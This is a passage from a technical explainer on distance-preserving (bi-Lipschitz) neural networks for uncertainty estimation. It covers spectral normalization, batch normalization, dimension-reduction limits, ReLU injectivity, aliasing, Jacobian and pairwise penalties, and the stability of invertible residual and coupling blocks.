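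2. Use the length of Wv as the estimate s of the spectral norm.
3. If s is greater than c, multiply W by c/s. Otherwise leave W as it is.

The review *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) describes a variant that always rescales the layer to a norm of exactly c. In the version above, which Behrmann et al. and Liu et al. use, c is only an upper bound on the norm.

If W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, its spectral norm is 3. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the estimate of this norm is the length of Wv, which is only 1.84. For c = 0.9, multiplying W by c/1.84 gives a matrix with norm 1.46, which is above 1. After one round of power iteration, the estimate is 2.998, and the norm after rescaling is 0.9006. Weights change little between training steps, so the saved v is usually a good starting point, and one round per step can be enough.

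The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the norm after rescaling can be slightly above c, as it is here. The rescaled norm stays below 1 as long as the estimate is more than c times the true norm. The estimate must therefore be less than 10% too low when c is 0.9, and less than 1% too low when c is 0.99.

Behrmann and colleagues calculated the exact largest singular value of every layer in their trained networks. In the normalized networks, all of these values were below 1 and roughly equal to c. In networks trained without spectral normalization, about two thirds of the layers had a value clearly above 1. Normalization raised the time for one training step on 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

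Rescaling shrinks every direction by the same factor. In the example matrix, it leaves the largest factor at 0.9 but also reduces the other from 0.5 to 0.15, although 0.5 was never too large. In a small network, one can avoid this by computing the singular value decomposition of each matrix and adjusting the singular values individually. *Transferability and interpretability of vibrational normalizing-flow coordinates* (2025), a paper on molecular vibrations, takes this approach. Its network has ten blocks, each with two hidden layers of eight units, and keeps every spectral norm below 1, so the theorem applies in full.

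### Convolutions

Image networks consist mostly of convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image. A convolution is a linear map, but its matrix has one row for every output value and is too large to write out. An early shortcut was to arrange the filter's weights in a small matrix and normalize that instead.

The small matrix can have a different spectral norm from the convolution. Consider a filter that adds each number in a list to its right-hand neighbour, with the last number's neighbour being the first. Its weights (1, 1), written as a matrix with one row, have a spectral norm of √2 ≈ 1.41. But the convolution turns a list of ones into a list of twos, so its norm is 2. If we divide the weights by 1.41, the convolution still has a norm of 1.41. The two norms are guaranteed to agree only for filters that cover a single pixel.

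Behrmann and colleagues avoid the shortcut by running power iteration on the convolution itself. They compute Wv by applying the convolution to an image-sized v, and they use the transposed convolution for Wᵀ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the same implementation for DUE. They describe it as exact for fully connected layers and single-pixel filters, and as an approximation from below for larger filters.

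### Batch normalization

Most residual networks also contain batch normalization, a layer that keeps the size of the features steady during training. For each channel i, it subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation sᵢ, multiplies by a learned scale γᵢ and adds a learned constant. After training, the means and standard deviations are fixed, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest |γᵢ|/sᵢ over all channels. For example, a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 multiplies differences between its inputs by 10.

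Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these factors in 15 image classifiers trained without spectral normalization. The factors reached about 12, and 95% of them were greater than 1. A branch with two such layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to 144 even if its convolutions had a norm of 1.

SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions. Where batch normalization directly follows a convolution, this has almost no effect on their combined output. Dividing the convolution's weights by 10 also divides the standard deviations of its outputs by 10, and batch normalization, which divides by those standard deviations, restores the original scale. Capping the convolution therefore limits the branch only if no batch normalization follows it or if the batch normalization is capped too.

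DUE adds this second cap by reducing the scales γᵢ whenever the layer's Lipschitz constant is too large. The cap depends on a running estimate of each channel's variance. This estimate fluctuates from batch to batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues had to average over more batches to reduce the instability.

Smith and colleagues found that networks were difficult to train when they held the Lipschitz constant of batch normalization below 1, which prevents the layer from enlarging weak channels. They moved batch normalization from the residual branch to between the blocks. Each block then satisfies the theorem, but the network's bounds must also include batch normalization. If its scaling factors range from 0.5 to 12, that layer alone has a distortion of 24.

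Behrmann and colleagues replaced batch normalization with ActNorm, which gives each channel a learned scale and shift that do not depend on the batch. They placed it before each block, so its scales enter the network's bounds in the same way.

### Coefficients above 1

The theorem needs α below 1, but according to Smith and colleagues, earlier work on uncertainty typically used coefficients between 3 and 6. Larger coefficients are used mainly to preserve accuracy. Liu and colleagues warn that an overly strict limit can push the blocks towards the identity map, which restricts what the network can learn, so they tune c on validation data. In DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest coefficient that did not significantly reduce accuracy, which was about 3 on CIFAR-10. For two-dimensional data and a medical regression task, they used 0.95.

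Behrmann and colleagues measured how much the strict condition reduces performance for branches with three convolutions. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.

| Coefficient c | Upper bound on α (c³) | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | none | 6.69% | 23.97% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 6.93% | 25.99% |
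| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8.71% | 29.45% |

At c = 0.9, the constraint barely raises the error on CIFAR-10. But over 39 blocks, the number given in the paper's appendix, the guaranteed lower constant is only about 10⁻²², which is almost no guarantee. At c = 0.5, the guaranteed constant is about 0.005, but the error on CIFAR-10 is two points higher than without the constraint, and on CIFAR-100 it is more than five points higher.

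The unconstrained network in the table is also less accurate than a standard network of similar size, which had an error of 5.50% on CIFAR-10. The changes needed for invertibility probably added about one percentage point to the error, even before any constraint on the weights.

Smith and colleagues found that the strict condition reduced accuracy more in a different architecture, but that a coefficient of 3 did not reduce it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% with a coefficient of 0.9, 95.8% with 3 and 95.5% without normalization. On small images of clothing, the figures were 90.6%, 92.5% and 92.2%. On handwritten digits, the coefficient made no noticeable difference.

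The cap also provides no useful lower bound when α is above 1, because 1 − α is then negative and distances are always at least zero. A branch with two convolutions, each limited to a spectral norm of 3, can have an α of 9. The cap then permits g(x) = −x, which makes the block's output, x + g(x), zero for every input.

Normalization might still make collapse less likely, since the trained weights may lie well below the cap. In Smith and colleagues' search for collisions, the ratio of feature distance to input distance was 0.17 with a coefficient of 3 and 0.14 with a coefficient of 9, compared with 0.15 without normalization. This is only weak evidence that normalization helps, since the networks may scale their features differently.

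### Layers outside the branch

The theorem also assumes that the sum x + g(x) passes unchanged to the next block. The original ResNet design applies a ReLU after the addition, which removes the lower bound even for the smallest possible α. If the branch outputs −3 for every input, its Lipschitz constant is 0 and x + g(x) preserves all distances. But the inputs 1 and 2 become −2 and −1, and the ReLU maps both to 0. Behrmann and colleagues use the later pre-activation design, which keeps the activation functions inside the branch.

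Some skip connections also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Where a network changes the size of its feature images, the skip connection often contains a convolution W, so the block computes Wx + g(x) instead of x + g(x). By the same triangle inequality, the block's lower constant is at least the smallest singular value of W minus α. Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value of W, so the smallest can be 0, and it must be 0 if W reduces the number of entries.

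The upper bound still holds under all these departures, provided that every layer is capped. A ReLU after the addition does not increase any distance, and a convolution on the skip connection replaces the 1 in 1 + α with its own norm. This is why DUE also caps batch normalization, so that the designer knows a limit on L2 before training starts.

But with coefficients of 3, that limit is enormous. A branch with two convolutions and two batch normalization layers, each capped at 3, has an α of up to 81. Ten such blocks have a guaranteed upper constant of 82¹⁰, or about 10¹⁹. For a readout with a gap of 2 and a weight distance of 1, the guaranteed radius is then about 10⁻¹⁹, far smaller than the smallest possible change to a digital image.

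## Dimension reduction, ReLU and pooling

The residual-block theorem applies only if every block outputs as many numbers as it receives. Image classifiers don't meet this condition because they end with far fewer features than pixels. DUE's network, for example, turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no map with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition, with a positive L1 and a finite L2, on its whole input space, whatever its layers and weights.

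### Why fewer features force collisions

Suppose a network has two input numbers and one feature. For each point on a circle in the input plane, we can subtract the feature of the opposite point from the feature of the point itself. This difference varies continuously around the circle and changes sign after half a turn, because the two points have swapped places. It must therefore be zero somewhere, which means that two opposite points have the same feature. The circle can have any radius, so inputs with the same feature can be arbitrarily far apart.

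The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to more dimensions. Any continuous map from a sphere in m + 1 dimensions to m numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same output. So if a network maps 3,072 input values to 640 features, any such sphere of radius 5 centred on an image contains two opposite points, 10 apart, with identical features.

Smith and colleagues use a different theorem, Brouwer's invariance of domain. By this theorem, if a continuous map from an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space never merges two points, its outputs fill a small ball around each output point. Suppose a map from such a region to only m < n features were bi-Lipschitz. It would be continuous and never merge two inputs, and appending n − m zeros to its features would change neither property. But the last n − m entries of the lengthened outputs are always zero, so the outputs cannot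 fill a ball. The argument works on any open region, so restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 doesn't make a bi-Lipschitz map possible.

Smith and colleagues say that earlier work on uncertainty had overlooked this, though they do not present it as new mathematics. Liu and colleagues accept the point in the later version of their SNGP paper. Their proposition about residual networks assumes equal dimensions, and they call strict preservation of distance impossible in practice.

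The obstacle may apply only to the last layer. Before its final average pooling, a standard wide residual network with 640 features has 640 channels of 8 by 8 values, or 40,960 numbers, which is more than the image has. The pooling replaces each channel with its mean. The dimension theorem rules out a positive L1 for the 640 means, but not for the 40,960 values before pooling.

### Finite samples and low-dimensional data

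The theorem does not apply to a finite data set or a lower-dimensional surface in the input space, because neither contains an open region. For example, the map (x1, x2) → x1 has L1 = 0 on the plane, since it sends (1, 2) and (1, 5) to the same value. But on the line x2 = 2x1, it divides every distance by √5, so its distortion is 1.

For finite sets, the main result is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. *Simple Analysis of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform under Neuroscience Constraints* (2020) states that for any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, some matrix multiplies every distance between the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The number of outputs the matrix needs grows only as ln(n)/ε² and does not depend on the original number of dimensions.

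*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) gives an explicit version for squared distances, with more than 8·ln(n)/ε² outputs, and credits it to Dasgupta and Gupta. Their own condition is slightly stricter:

k ≥ 4·ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images, so ln(n) is about 11. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives 529 outputs. Squared distances then change by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so distances change by a factor between 0.71 and 1.22, and the distortion is at most 1.73. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 9,431 outputs, about three times as many numbers as each image contains, so the lemma doesn't help reduce the dimension of such small images at that precision.

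A random matrix achieves this by projecting every image onto a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space and multiplying the result by √(d/k). The projection keeps about k/d of the squared length of a fixed difference between two images, and the multiplication approximately restores the original length. The probability of a large deviation falls exponentially with k, so a k proportional to ln(n) is enough for all 1.8 billion pairs at once.

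A nonlinear network can't do much better in general. According to *TopP&R* (2023), some sets of n points require nearly as many dimensions even if the map is nonlinear. With too few features, the distortion is large even on a finite set. If a network maps a 100-by-100 grid of points with spacing 1 to a single feature, the 10,000 feature values must lie at least L1 apart, so they span at least 9,999·L1. No two grid points are more than about 140 apart, so the values span at most about 140·L2. The distortion is therefore at least 71, and it grows as the grid gets finer.

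*Persistent homology for low-complexity models* (2017) presents a version of the lemma, due to Gordon, that also covers infinite sets. This version replaces the number of points with the Gaussian width of the set of directions between them. The width is the average, over random Gaussian vectors, of the vector's largest inner product with any of these directions. The required number of features is roughly the squared width divided by ε². A flat subspace of s dimensions has a width of about √s, so images confined to a 20-dimensional subspace would need about 80 features at ε = 0.5, however many images there are. The squared width for the whole input space is about n, so the rule requires more than n features, which agrees with the dimension theorem.

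### SNGP's appeal to these results

Both versions of the SNGP paper note that a network can nearly preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension, and the later one cites Blum (2006), a paper on random projections. They are right that this is possible, but that gives little reason to expect it in a trained SNGP model. A random matrix works because it isn't chosen to discard any particular directions. SNGP trains its weights to classify, and spectral normalization doesn't prevent them from discarding directions.

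*Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) similarly notes that the SNGP paper refers to methods for preserving distances after dimension reduction but does not use them. The 2023 paper compares shrinking the skip connection with a dense layer that has spectral normalization and with a singular value decomposition. The decomposition keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it can preserve distances within the training data very well. But it discards the directions in which those data hardly vary, and an unfamiliar input may differ from the training data in those directions.

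A random projection has the advantage that its guarantee very probably extends to a new photograph chosen independently of the matrix, since the photograph adds only 60,000 pairs to the 1.8 billion. But someone who knows the matrix can construct collisions that break the guarantee. A projection from 3,072 to 529 dimensions sends 2,543 independent directions to zero, so adding any of them to an image leaves its features unchanged.

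### How many outputs a ReLU layer needs

A ReLU layer can merge inputs even when it keeps the number of dimensions. For example, a layer that applies ReLU separately to two inputs, x1 and x2, sends every point with two negative coordinates to (0, 0). It projects points with only one negative coordinate onto an axis. It preserves distances only where both coordinates are positive.

No square ReLU layer is injective on the whole input space. Puthawala and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer without biases is injective exactly when, for every input x, the weight vectors of the active units span the input space. For almost every x, each unit is active at either x or −x, but not both. Spanning the space takes at least n active units at x and another n at −x, so a layer with n inputs needs at least 2n outputs. Biases don't lower this number, because they are negligible far from the origin.

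A ReLU layer with n inputs is injective with 2n outputs if it computes n independent linear combinations of the inputs and the negative of each, all scaled by any positive factors. The map from x to (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)) is an example with n = 1. Random Gaussian weights need more outputs. Puthawala and colleagues show that, for large n, a layer with such weights is almost never injective with up to 3.3 times as many outputs as inputs, and almost always injective with at least 10.5 times as many.

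Puthawala and colleagues show that one doubling of the width over the whole network can be enough. Doubling it at every layer would multiply the width by 1,024 over ten layers. A layer also doesn't need extra outputs if its ReLUs never receive a negative number.

As with leaky ReLU, an injective ReLU layer can have a small L1. If n = 1 and the factor on the negative side is 0.1, the inverse can magnify errors about tenfold. Freeman and Haider proved that the L1 of an injective ReLU layer is at least half its smallest local stretching. They add that numerical experiments strongly suggest no factor larger than one half works for every layer.

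### The smallest possible distortion of a ReLU layer

A ReLU layer has a distortion of at least √2 on the whole space, whatever its weights and biases. *The Optimal Condition Number for ReLU Function* (Xia and Zhou, 2025) proves this by comparing an input x of length 1 with −x. Without biases, no unit is positive at both, so the two outputs are perpendicular. Each output has length at most L2, so by Pythagoras they are at most √2·L2 apart. The inputs are 2 apart, which gives L1 ≤ L2/√2. Adding biases does not lower the bound on distortion, again because they become negligible far from the origin.

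Xia and Zhou also prove that very wide layers with Gaussian weights and no biases come arbitrarily close to √2. They conclude that such weights may be an optimal starting point for a network that should preserve distances. This applies to a single untrained layer, and repeated layers distort more.

Their formula shows how much a very wide random layer shrinks distances when its weights are scaled to preserve lengths. Such a layer preserves the distance between two nearby inputs almost exactly. For two inputs of length 1 with an angle θ between them, each layer changes cos θ to (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π. Opposite inputs start 2 apart and are 1.41 apart after one layer, 1.17 after two and 0.54 after ten. The distortion of ten such layers is therefore at least 3.7, while multiplying ten factors of √2 gives an upper bound of 32.

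### Strided convolution and aliasing

Residual networks keep their ReLUs inside the branches, where the skip connection protects distances, but the networks still shrink the image. Most use strided convolution, which moves the filter two pixels at a time instead of one. Smith and colleagues explain that this gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second row and column. Average and max pooling are also equivalent to applying an operation at every pixel and then discarding some of the pixels. We can therefore treat the network as a sequence of full-size layers with a fixed discarding step between some of them.

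Discarding pixels makes some patterns indistinguishable. Consider the signal

(1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

and a constant signal of eight ones. They differ by 2 in four places, so they are 4 apart. If we keep only every second value, starting with the first, both become (1, 1, 1, 1). The fast oscillation now looks like a constant, an effect called aliasing.

A signal can be described as a sum of waves. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, we can recover the signal exactly from the values we keep if every wave has more than two of those values per cycle. When we keep every second pixel, this condition requires every wave to be longer than four pixels. After two such steps, the minimum rises to eight pixels.

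We can remove the short waves before discarding pixels. Averaging each value with its neighbour turns the oscillating signal into zeros and leaves the constant one unchanged, so the two stay distinct. But the oscillating signal now gives the same result as a signal of eight zeros. Smith and colleagues point out that halving the number of values loses n/2 dimensions with or without filtering. Filtering determines which differences disappear, so a designer can discard fine detail and keep broad shapes.

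### The low-frequency theorem

Smith and colleagues propose that residual networks preserve the differences that survive discarding. Let H(x) be the image x after removing all waves above a cutoff frequency. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions, a residual block f(x) = x + g(x) satisfies

(1 − L)·‖H(x) − H(y)‖ ≤ ‖H(f(x)) − H(f(y))‖

for some L below 1. This is a lower bound in which the input distance d is the distance between blurred images. It does not conflict with the dimension theorem, because d is zero for images that differ only in fine detail. It also offers no protection against an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in its fine texture.

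The proof follows the one for ordinary residual blocks, except that the branch g now has to shrink the distance between blurred images. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor, and a spectral norm below 1 keeps all these factors below 1. A ReLU is harder to control because it multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which moves content between frequencies.

The theorem therefore requires that the branch have a Lipschitz constant below 1 and that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two images entering each ReLU. Low frequencies dominate when the band below the cutoff contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width. Smith and colleagues argue that mixing the frequencies can then only reduce the content of the low band. They do not prove that low frequencies dominate in every intermediate layer, which is needed to extend the result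 to a whole network.

The argument about the ReLU has a gap. It replaces the frequency components with their absolute values, but contributions from different frequencies can reinforce or cancel each other. A four-pixel signal gives a counterexample. Let x = (−1, 3, 3, 3) and y = (0, 0, 0, 0), and let H keep only the mean, the lowest frequency. The difference x − y meets the condition because its four frequency components have sizes 8, 4, 4 and 4, and the largest is the mean component. The means of x and y are 2 apart. After the ReLU, x becomes (0, 3, 3, 3) and the means are 2.25 apart, so the low-frequency distance has grown.

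The theorem then fails too. The branch g(x) = −(8/9)·ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 8/9. Its block turns x into (−1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has mean 0, and leaves y unchanged. The blurred outputs are identical, although the blurred inputs were not. A final average pooling, which keeps only the mean of each channel, would merge them. The theorem may still describe what happens for typical images, but experiments would have to establish this.

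### The test on FashionMNIST

Smith and colleagues trained small residual networks on FashionMNIST, which contains small images of clothing, using different spectral normalization coefficients and 25 random starts for each coefficient. They measured how often the branch shrank the low-frequency distance between pairs of images, and how often low frequencies dominated in the hidden layers. The table gives the range across four positions in the network.

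| Coefficient | Branch shrinks low-frequency distance | Low frequencies dominate in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 100% | 18–51% |
| 3 | 98–100% | 24–53% |
| 6 | 92–100% | 24–53% |
| 9 | 85–100% | 25–54% |
| No normalization | 86–100% | 24–53% |

Low frequencies dominated in 86% of the original images but in far fewer hidden representations, so the theorem's conditions cannot explain why the branches nearly always shrank the distance. Smith and colleagues think the condition is stricter than necessary. They also describe checking the images and feature maps themselves, whereas the theorem requires low frequencies to dominate the difference between two images or two feature maps.

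The 100% result for coefficients below 1 may not be evidence. The paper gives two formulas for the tested quantity, and only one applies the filter H after the branch g, as the theorem requires. The other, which describes the actual calculation, applies the filter first, so the test compares g(H(x)) with g(H(y)). Any branch with a Lipschitz constant below 1 brings these closer together than H(x) and H(y), regardless of the frequencies. The results for coefficients of 3 and above are more informative because they aren't guaranteed.

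The test also counts how often the distance shrinks, but not by how much. If a branch shrinks the distance by only 1%, the lower bound for the block is 0.01. The test covers only ordinary pairs, whereas the search for collisions found low-frequency changes that hardly moved the features.

The strongest evidence against the proposed explanation comes from the unnormalized networks. Smith and colleagues wanted to explain why spectral normalization works well even with coefficients above 1. But if the branches of ordinary residual networks shrink low-frequency distances just as often, this shrinkage can't explain any advantage of normalized networks. On CIFAR-10, the branches shrank these distances for every tested pair in all 13 blocks, with and without normalization. At most, the shrinkage could help explain why residual networks in general keep natural images apart.

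It may not be necessary for that either. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the first block's branch shrank the distance for only 55–69% of pairs at coefficients from 3 to 9, and for 60% without normalization. All of these networks still separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9997. They did so without the property that was supposed to explain their success, but the test is easy, so it cannot show that low-frequency distances are irrelevant.

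Smith and colleagues report that networks with coefficients above 1 often violated the property early in training but satisfied it more often later. They give no theoretical explanation. Training itself may favour branches that make small changes to broad shapes. If so, the coefficient would matter less than the residual design and the data.

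## Penalties, invertible networks and bi-Lipschitz architectures

Spectral normalization limits each weight matrix and relies on the skip connections for the lower bound. Designers can also add a penalty to the training loss, use layers with an exact inverse, or build a network whose formula fixes L1 and L2 before training. Penalties work with almost any architecture but don't guarantee the bounds. Fixing the constants does, though it restricts the functions that the network can compute.

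### DUQ's gradient penalty

DUQ compares the features of an input with one reference point per class, called a centroid. As Kinoshita and Toyoizumi describe it, DUQ multiplies the features h(x) by a learned matrix W_c for each class c and computes

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where e_c is the centroid, n is its number of entries and σ is a chosen length scale. K_c is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 away from it. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c, and if even this value is small, it treats the input as unfamiliar.

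The training loss pushes K_c toward 1 for inputs of class c and toward 0 for all others. Each class centroid is a moving average of W_c h(x). With a memory factor of 0.99 and the same number of class c examples in every batch, the new centroid is 99% the old one and 1% the batch average.

To discourage feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty with weight λ:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The penalty is two-sided and grows as the gradient norm moves above or below 1. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi print it without the outer square, but that version would simply decrease as the gradient norm shrinks.

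By the chain rule, the gradient of the sum of the K_c with respect to x is J(x)ᵀq, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the features and q is the gradient of the sum with respect to the features. The penalty therefore constrains J(x) only through the single direction q in feature space, so the smallest singular value of J(x) can still be 0.

For example, take one class and one feature, with W_c = 1, e_c = 0 and σ = 1, and inputs (x1, x2) with x1 between 0 and 1. The feature map h(x1, x2) = √(−2·ln x1) gives K_c = x1. The gradient of K_c is (1, 0) at every input, so the penalty is 0 everywhere, but this guarantees neither bound. The inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1000) have the same feature, so L1 = 0. The feature gets steeper without limit as x1 approaches 1, so L2 is infinite.

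The penalty can also be nonzero for a map that preserves every distance. K_c is largest at the centroid, so its gradient there is 0 for any smooth feature map. With one class, an input at the centroid receives the full penalty λ even if h is the identity.

In practice, the penalty may still make a network respond more to changes in its training inputs. But training evaluates the penalty at only a limited number of inputs, and Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that its effect elsewhere is unclear. Each training step also takes more computation, because the optimizer has to differentiate a gradient.

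### Penalties on the whole Jacobian

A penalty on all singular values of the Jacobian avoids the problem of the single direction. The contractive autoencoder penalizes the sum of the squared singular values. This pushes all of them towards 0, which favors only the upper bound and makes collapse more likely. Another penalty, ‖JᵀJ − I‖², equals the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)² over the singular values σᵢ and pushes each of them towards 1. Penalties on the determinant control only the product of the singular values, which is 1 whether the values are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01.

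Zhan and colleagues use a looser penalty in their bi-Lipschitz autoencoder, BLAE. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input to a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the code. For a chosen κ of at least 1, the penalty at each input is

max(0, 1/κ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − κ)²

With κ = 2, singular values of 0.6 and 1.8 cost nothing, while 0.1 and 1.8 cost 0.16.

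BLAE applies this penalty to the decoder. An encoder has fewer outputs than inputs, so its smallest singular value over the whole input space is always 0. For an encoder with 3,072 inputs and 640 features, the penalty ‖JᵀJ − I‖² can't fall below 2,432, because each lost dimension adds at least 1. A decoder has more outputs than inputs, so it doesn't have this problem. If it exactly reverses the encoder on the data, bounds on the decoder also bound the encoder there.

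Zhan and colleagues argue that requiring all singular values to be 1 would take too many code dimensions. By their count, an exact distance-preserving code for a general curved surface of dimension 10 needs more than 50 numbers, while a bi-Lipschitz code needs at most 20. But they prove only that some κ exists for the shorter code, and this κ could be very large.

Penalties on the Jacobian constrain a map only locally. The map that winds the number line around a circle satisfies all the two-sided penalties above, yet it sends inputs a full turn apart to the same point.

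### Pairwise distances and the bi-Lipschitz autoencoder

BLAE therefore adds a penalty on pairs of training examples. Let d be the distance between two examples along the data, estimated by the shortest path through a graph of near neighbours, and let z be the straight-line distance between their codes. If d exceeds a threshold δ, the pair costs

max(0, ln(ε·d/z))

The penalty is 0 when the ratio z/d is at least ε. With ε = 0.3, two examples 10 apart incur no penalty if their codes are at least 3 apart, and a penalty of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 if their codes are 1 apart. An encoder could avoid this penalty by enlarging all its codes, so BLAE also penalizes pairs with a ratio above 1.

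These penalties follow from a theorem by Zhan and colleagues that a continuous map on a compact domain is injective if and only if it separates distant inputs. In the proof, the ratio z/d is continuous on the set of input pairs at least δ apart and, for an injective map, positive. Because this set is compact, the ratio attains its minimum there, so the minimum is also positive.

The theorem covers every pair in the domain, but the penalty is computed only on training examples. We can extend its guarantee to other inputs if the examples are dense enough and the encoder's L2 is known. Suppose all pairs of examples have a ratio of at least 0.3, L2 is 1, and every input lies within 0.1 of an example. Two inputs 5 apart then have nearby examples at least 4.8 apart, whose codes are at least 1.44 apart. The inputs' own codes differ from these by at most 0.1 each, so they are at least 1.24 apart.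 For photographs, no realistic training set comes this close to every input.

Zhan and colleagues tested BLAE on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, with a strip cut out. A good two-dimensional code unrolls the sheet. They measured what share of each point's nearest neighbours along the sheet remained nearest neighbours in the code. The share was 96% for BLAE, 52% for an ordinary autoencoder, and 90% for SPAE, an autoencoder that pushes all distance ratios towards one constant.

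They then removed parts of BLAE. With only the Jacobian penalty, the network failed to unroll the sheet. With only the pairwise penalties, it unrolled the sheet but left irregular edges and uneven spacing. With both, the result was close to the original flat sheet. Adding the pairwise penalties to two other autoencoders with Jacobian penalties also made them unroll the sheet. This is good evidence that those methods had failed to unroll it because distant parts of the sheet collided.

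BLAE's advantage depends on the data and the length of the code. When Zhan and colleagues used a looser spiral, all the methods unrolled the sheet. On images of a single handwritten 3, rotated and resized with uneven coverage of the angles, BLAE kept 87% of the neighbours. GRAE, which trains its encoder to match the output of a classical dimension-reduction method, kept 91% and also reconstructed the images better. On data from seven types of brain cell, a classifier trained on the codes reached 92.5% accuracy with BLAE and 90.0% with an ordinary autoencoder. With 32 numbers per code instead of two, the accuracies were closer, at 96.3% and 95.6%.

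On the Swiss roll, BLAE took 171 seconds to train and the ordinary autoencoder took 136. BLAE saves work by computing singular values for only a tenth of each batch. The main obstacle to larger tasks is the table of distances between all pairs of examples, which for 1.2 million photographs would have about 1.4 trillion entries. Zhan and colleagues suggest computing the table for a subset of the examples and, for each remaining example, using its nearest neighbour in that subset.

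### Reconstruction losses

Training an ordinary autoencoder only minimizes the difference between each input and its reconstruction, with no penalty on the distances between features. The features have to preserve information about the input, but those of two different inputs can be very close together, because a steep enough decoder can still map them to different reconstructions.

If we limit the steepness of the decoder, reconstruction does give a lower bound. Let M be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and let r and r' be the reconstruction errors for x and x'. The two reconstructions are at most M·‖h(x) − h(x')‖ apart, so by the triangle inequality

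‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≥ (‖x − x'‖ − r − r') / M

If two inputs are 5 apart, both errors are 0.1 and M is 10, the features are at least 0.48 apart. If M is 10,000, this lower bound falls to 0.00048.

This bound holds for any encoder, including one with ReLU layers and fewer features than input dimensions. It does not contradict the dimension theorem, because inputs that share features cannot all have small reconstruction errors. We can also measure the error for a new input to check whether the bound is informative for it. The weak point is M, because a guaranteed value usually has to come from the product of the layer norms, which can be far too large.

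Without a limit on M, more data does not necessarily prevent the collapse. When Zhan and colleagues repeated their experiment on the V-shaped curve with 200 points instead of 20, an ordinary autoencoder with 16 hidden units per layer still gave the two arms overlapping codes. They explain that the decoder needs sharp turns to separate overlapping codes, and that training gets stuck when the decoder cannot produce them.

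### Inverting a residual block

An invertible network needs no decoder, since we can recover the input from the full output by running the layers backwards. For a residual block y = x + g(x), no formula gives x directly. The design of Behrmann and colleagues uses fixed-point iteration. Start with x₀ = y and repeat

x_{k+1} = y − g(x_k)

The true x satisfies x = y − g(x). Subtracting the two equations shows that the new error is the difference between g(x) and g(x_k). If the branch g has Lipschitz constant α, this difference is at most α times the old error, so when α is below 1 the error shrinks at every step from any starting point.

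For g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3, the iteration gives 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, approaching the correct value of 2. The error halves at each step. Shrinking the initial error by a factor of a million takes 20 steps at α = 0.5, up to 132 at α = 0.9 and up to 1,375 at α = 0.99.

The iteration can fail even when an inverse exists. For example, the block x + 5x = 6x can be inverted by dividing by 6, but its branch has α = 5, so each step of the iteration multiplies the error by five.

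### Why an invertible network can have an unstable inverse

Even if each block is solved accurately, running the remaining blocks backwards can magnify any error left. With α = 0.9, nine blocks can turn an error of one millionth into an error of 1,000.

Many invertible networks use coupling blocks instead, which do have an inverse formula. A coupling block splits its input into two parts, u and v, and computes

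(u, v) → (u, s(u)·v + t(u))

where s and t are learned functions and s is never 0. Since u passes through unchanged, we can compute s(u) and t(u) again, subtract t(u) from the second part and divide by s(u). The functions s and t need no inverse and no Lipschitz limit.

This freedom makes the inverse unstable. Suppose u and v are single numbers, s(u) = eᵘ and t(u) = 0. At u = −20, the block multiplies v by about 2·10⁻⁹. The inverse divides by the same factor, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ becomes an error of about 5.

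Keeping s between 0.5 and 1 prevents this division by tiny numbers, but it doesn't give global bi-Lipschitz constants. If s varies with u, the output s(u)·v changes with u at a rate proportional to v, so the block gets steeper without limit as v grows. The same happens in the inverse. Such a block therefore has L1 = 0 and no finite L2 on the whole input space, even though it is invertible everywhere.

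Glow contains many coupling blocks with a variable scale, which can explain why Behrmann, Vicol and their co-authors got infinite reconstructions of random noise. Training had kept the inverse stable for familiar images but not for noise.

Fixing s at 1 gives an additive coupling block, which does have global bounds. If t has Lipschitz constant τ, the block and its inverse both have a Lipschitz constant of at most (τ + √(τ² + 4))/2. For τ = 1 this bound is about 1.62, so L1 is at least about 0.62. Composing ten such blocks guarantees an L1 of only about 0.008.

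An unstable inverse can disrupt training even when reconstructions aren't needed. Some invertible networks save memory by discarding their hidden values during training and recomputing them backwards from the output. Instability can introduce errors into these recomputed values, which make the gradients wrong.

### A network with two prescribed constants

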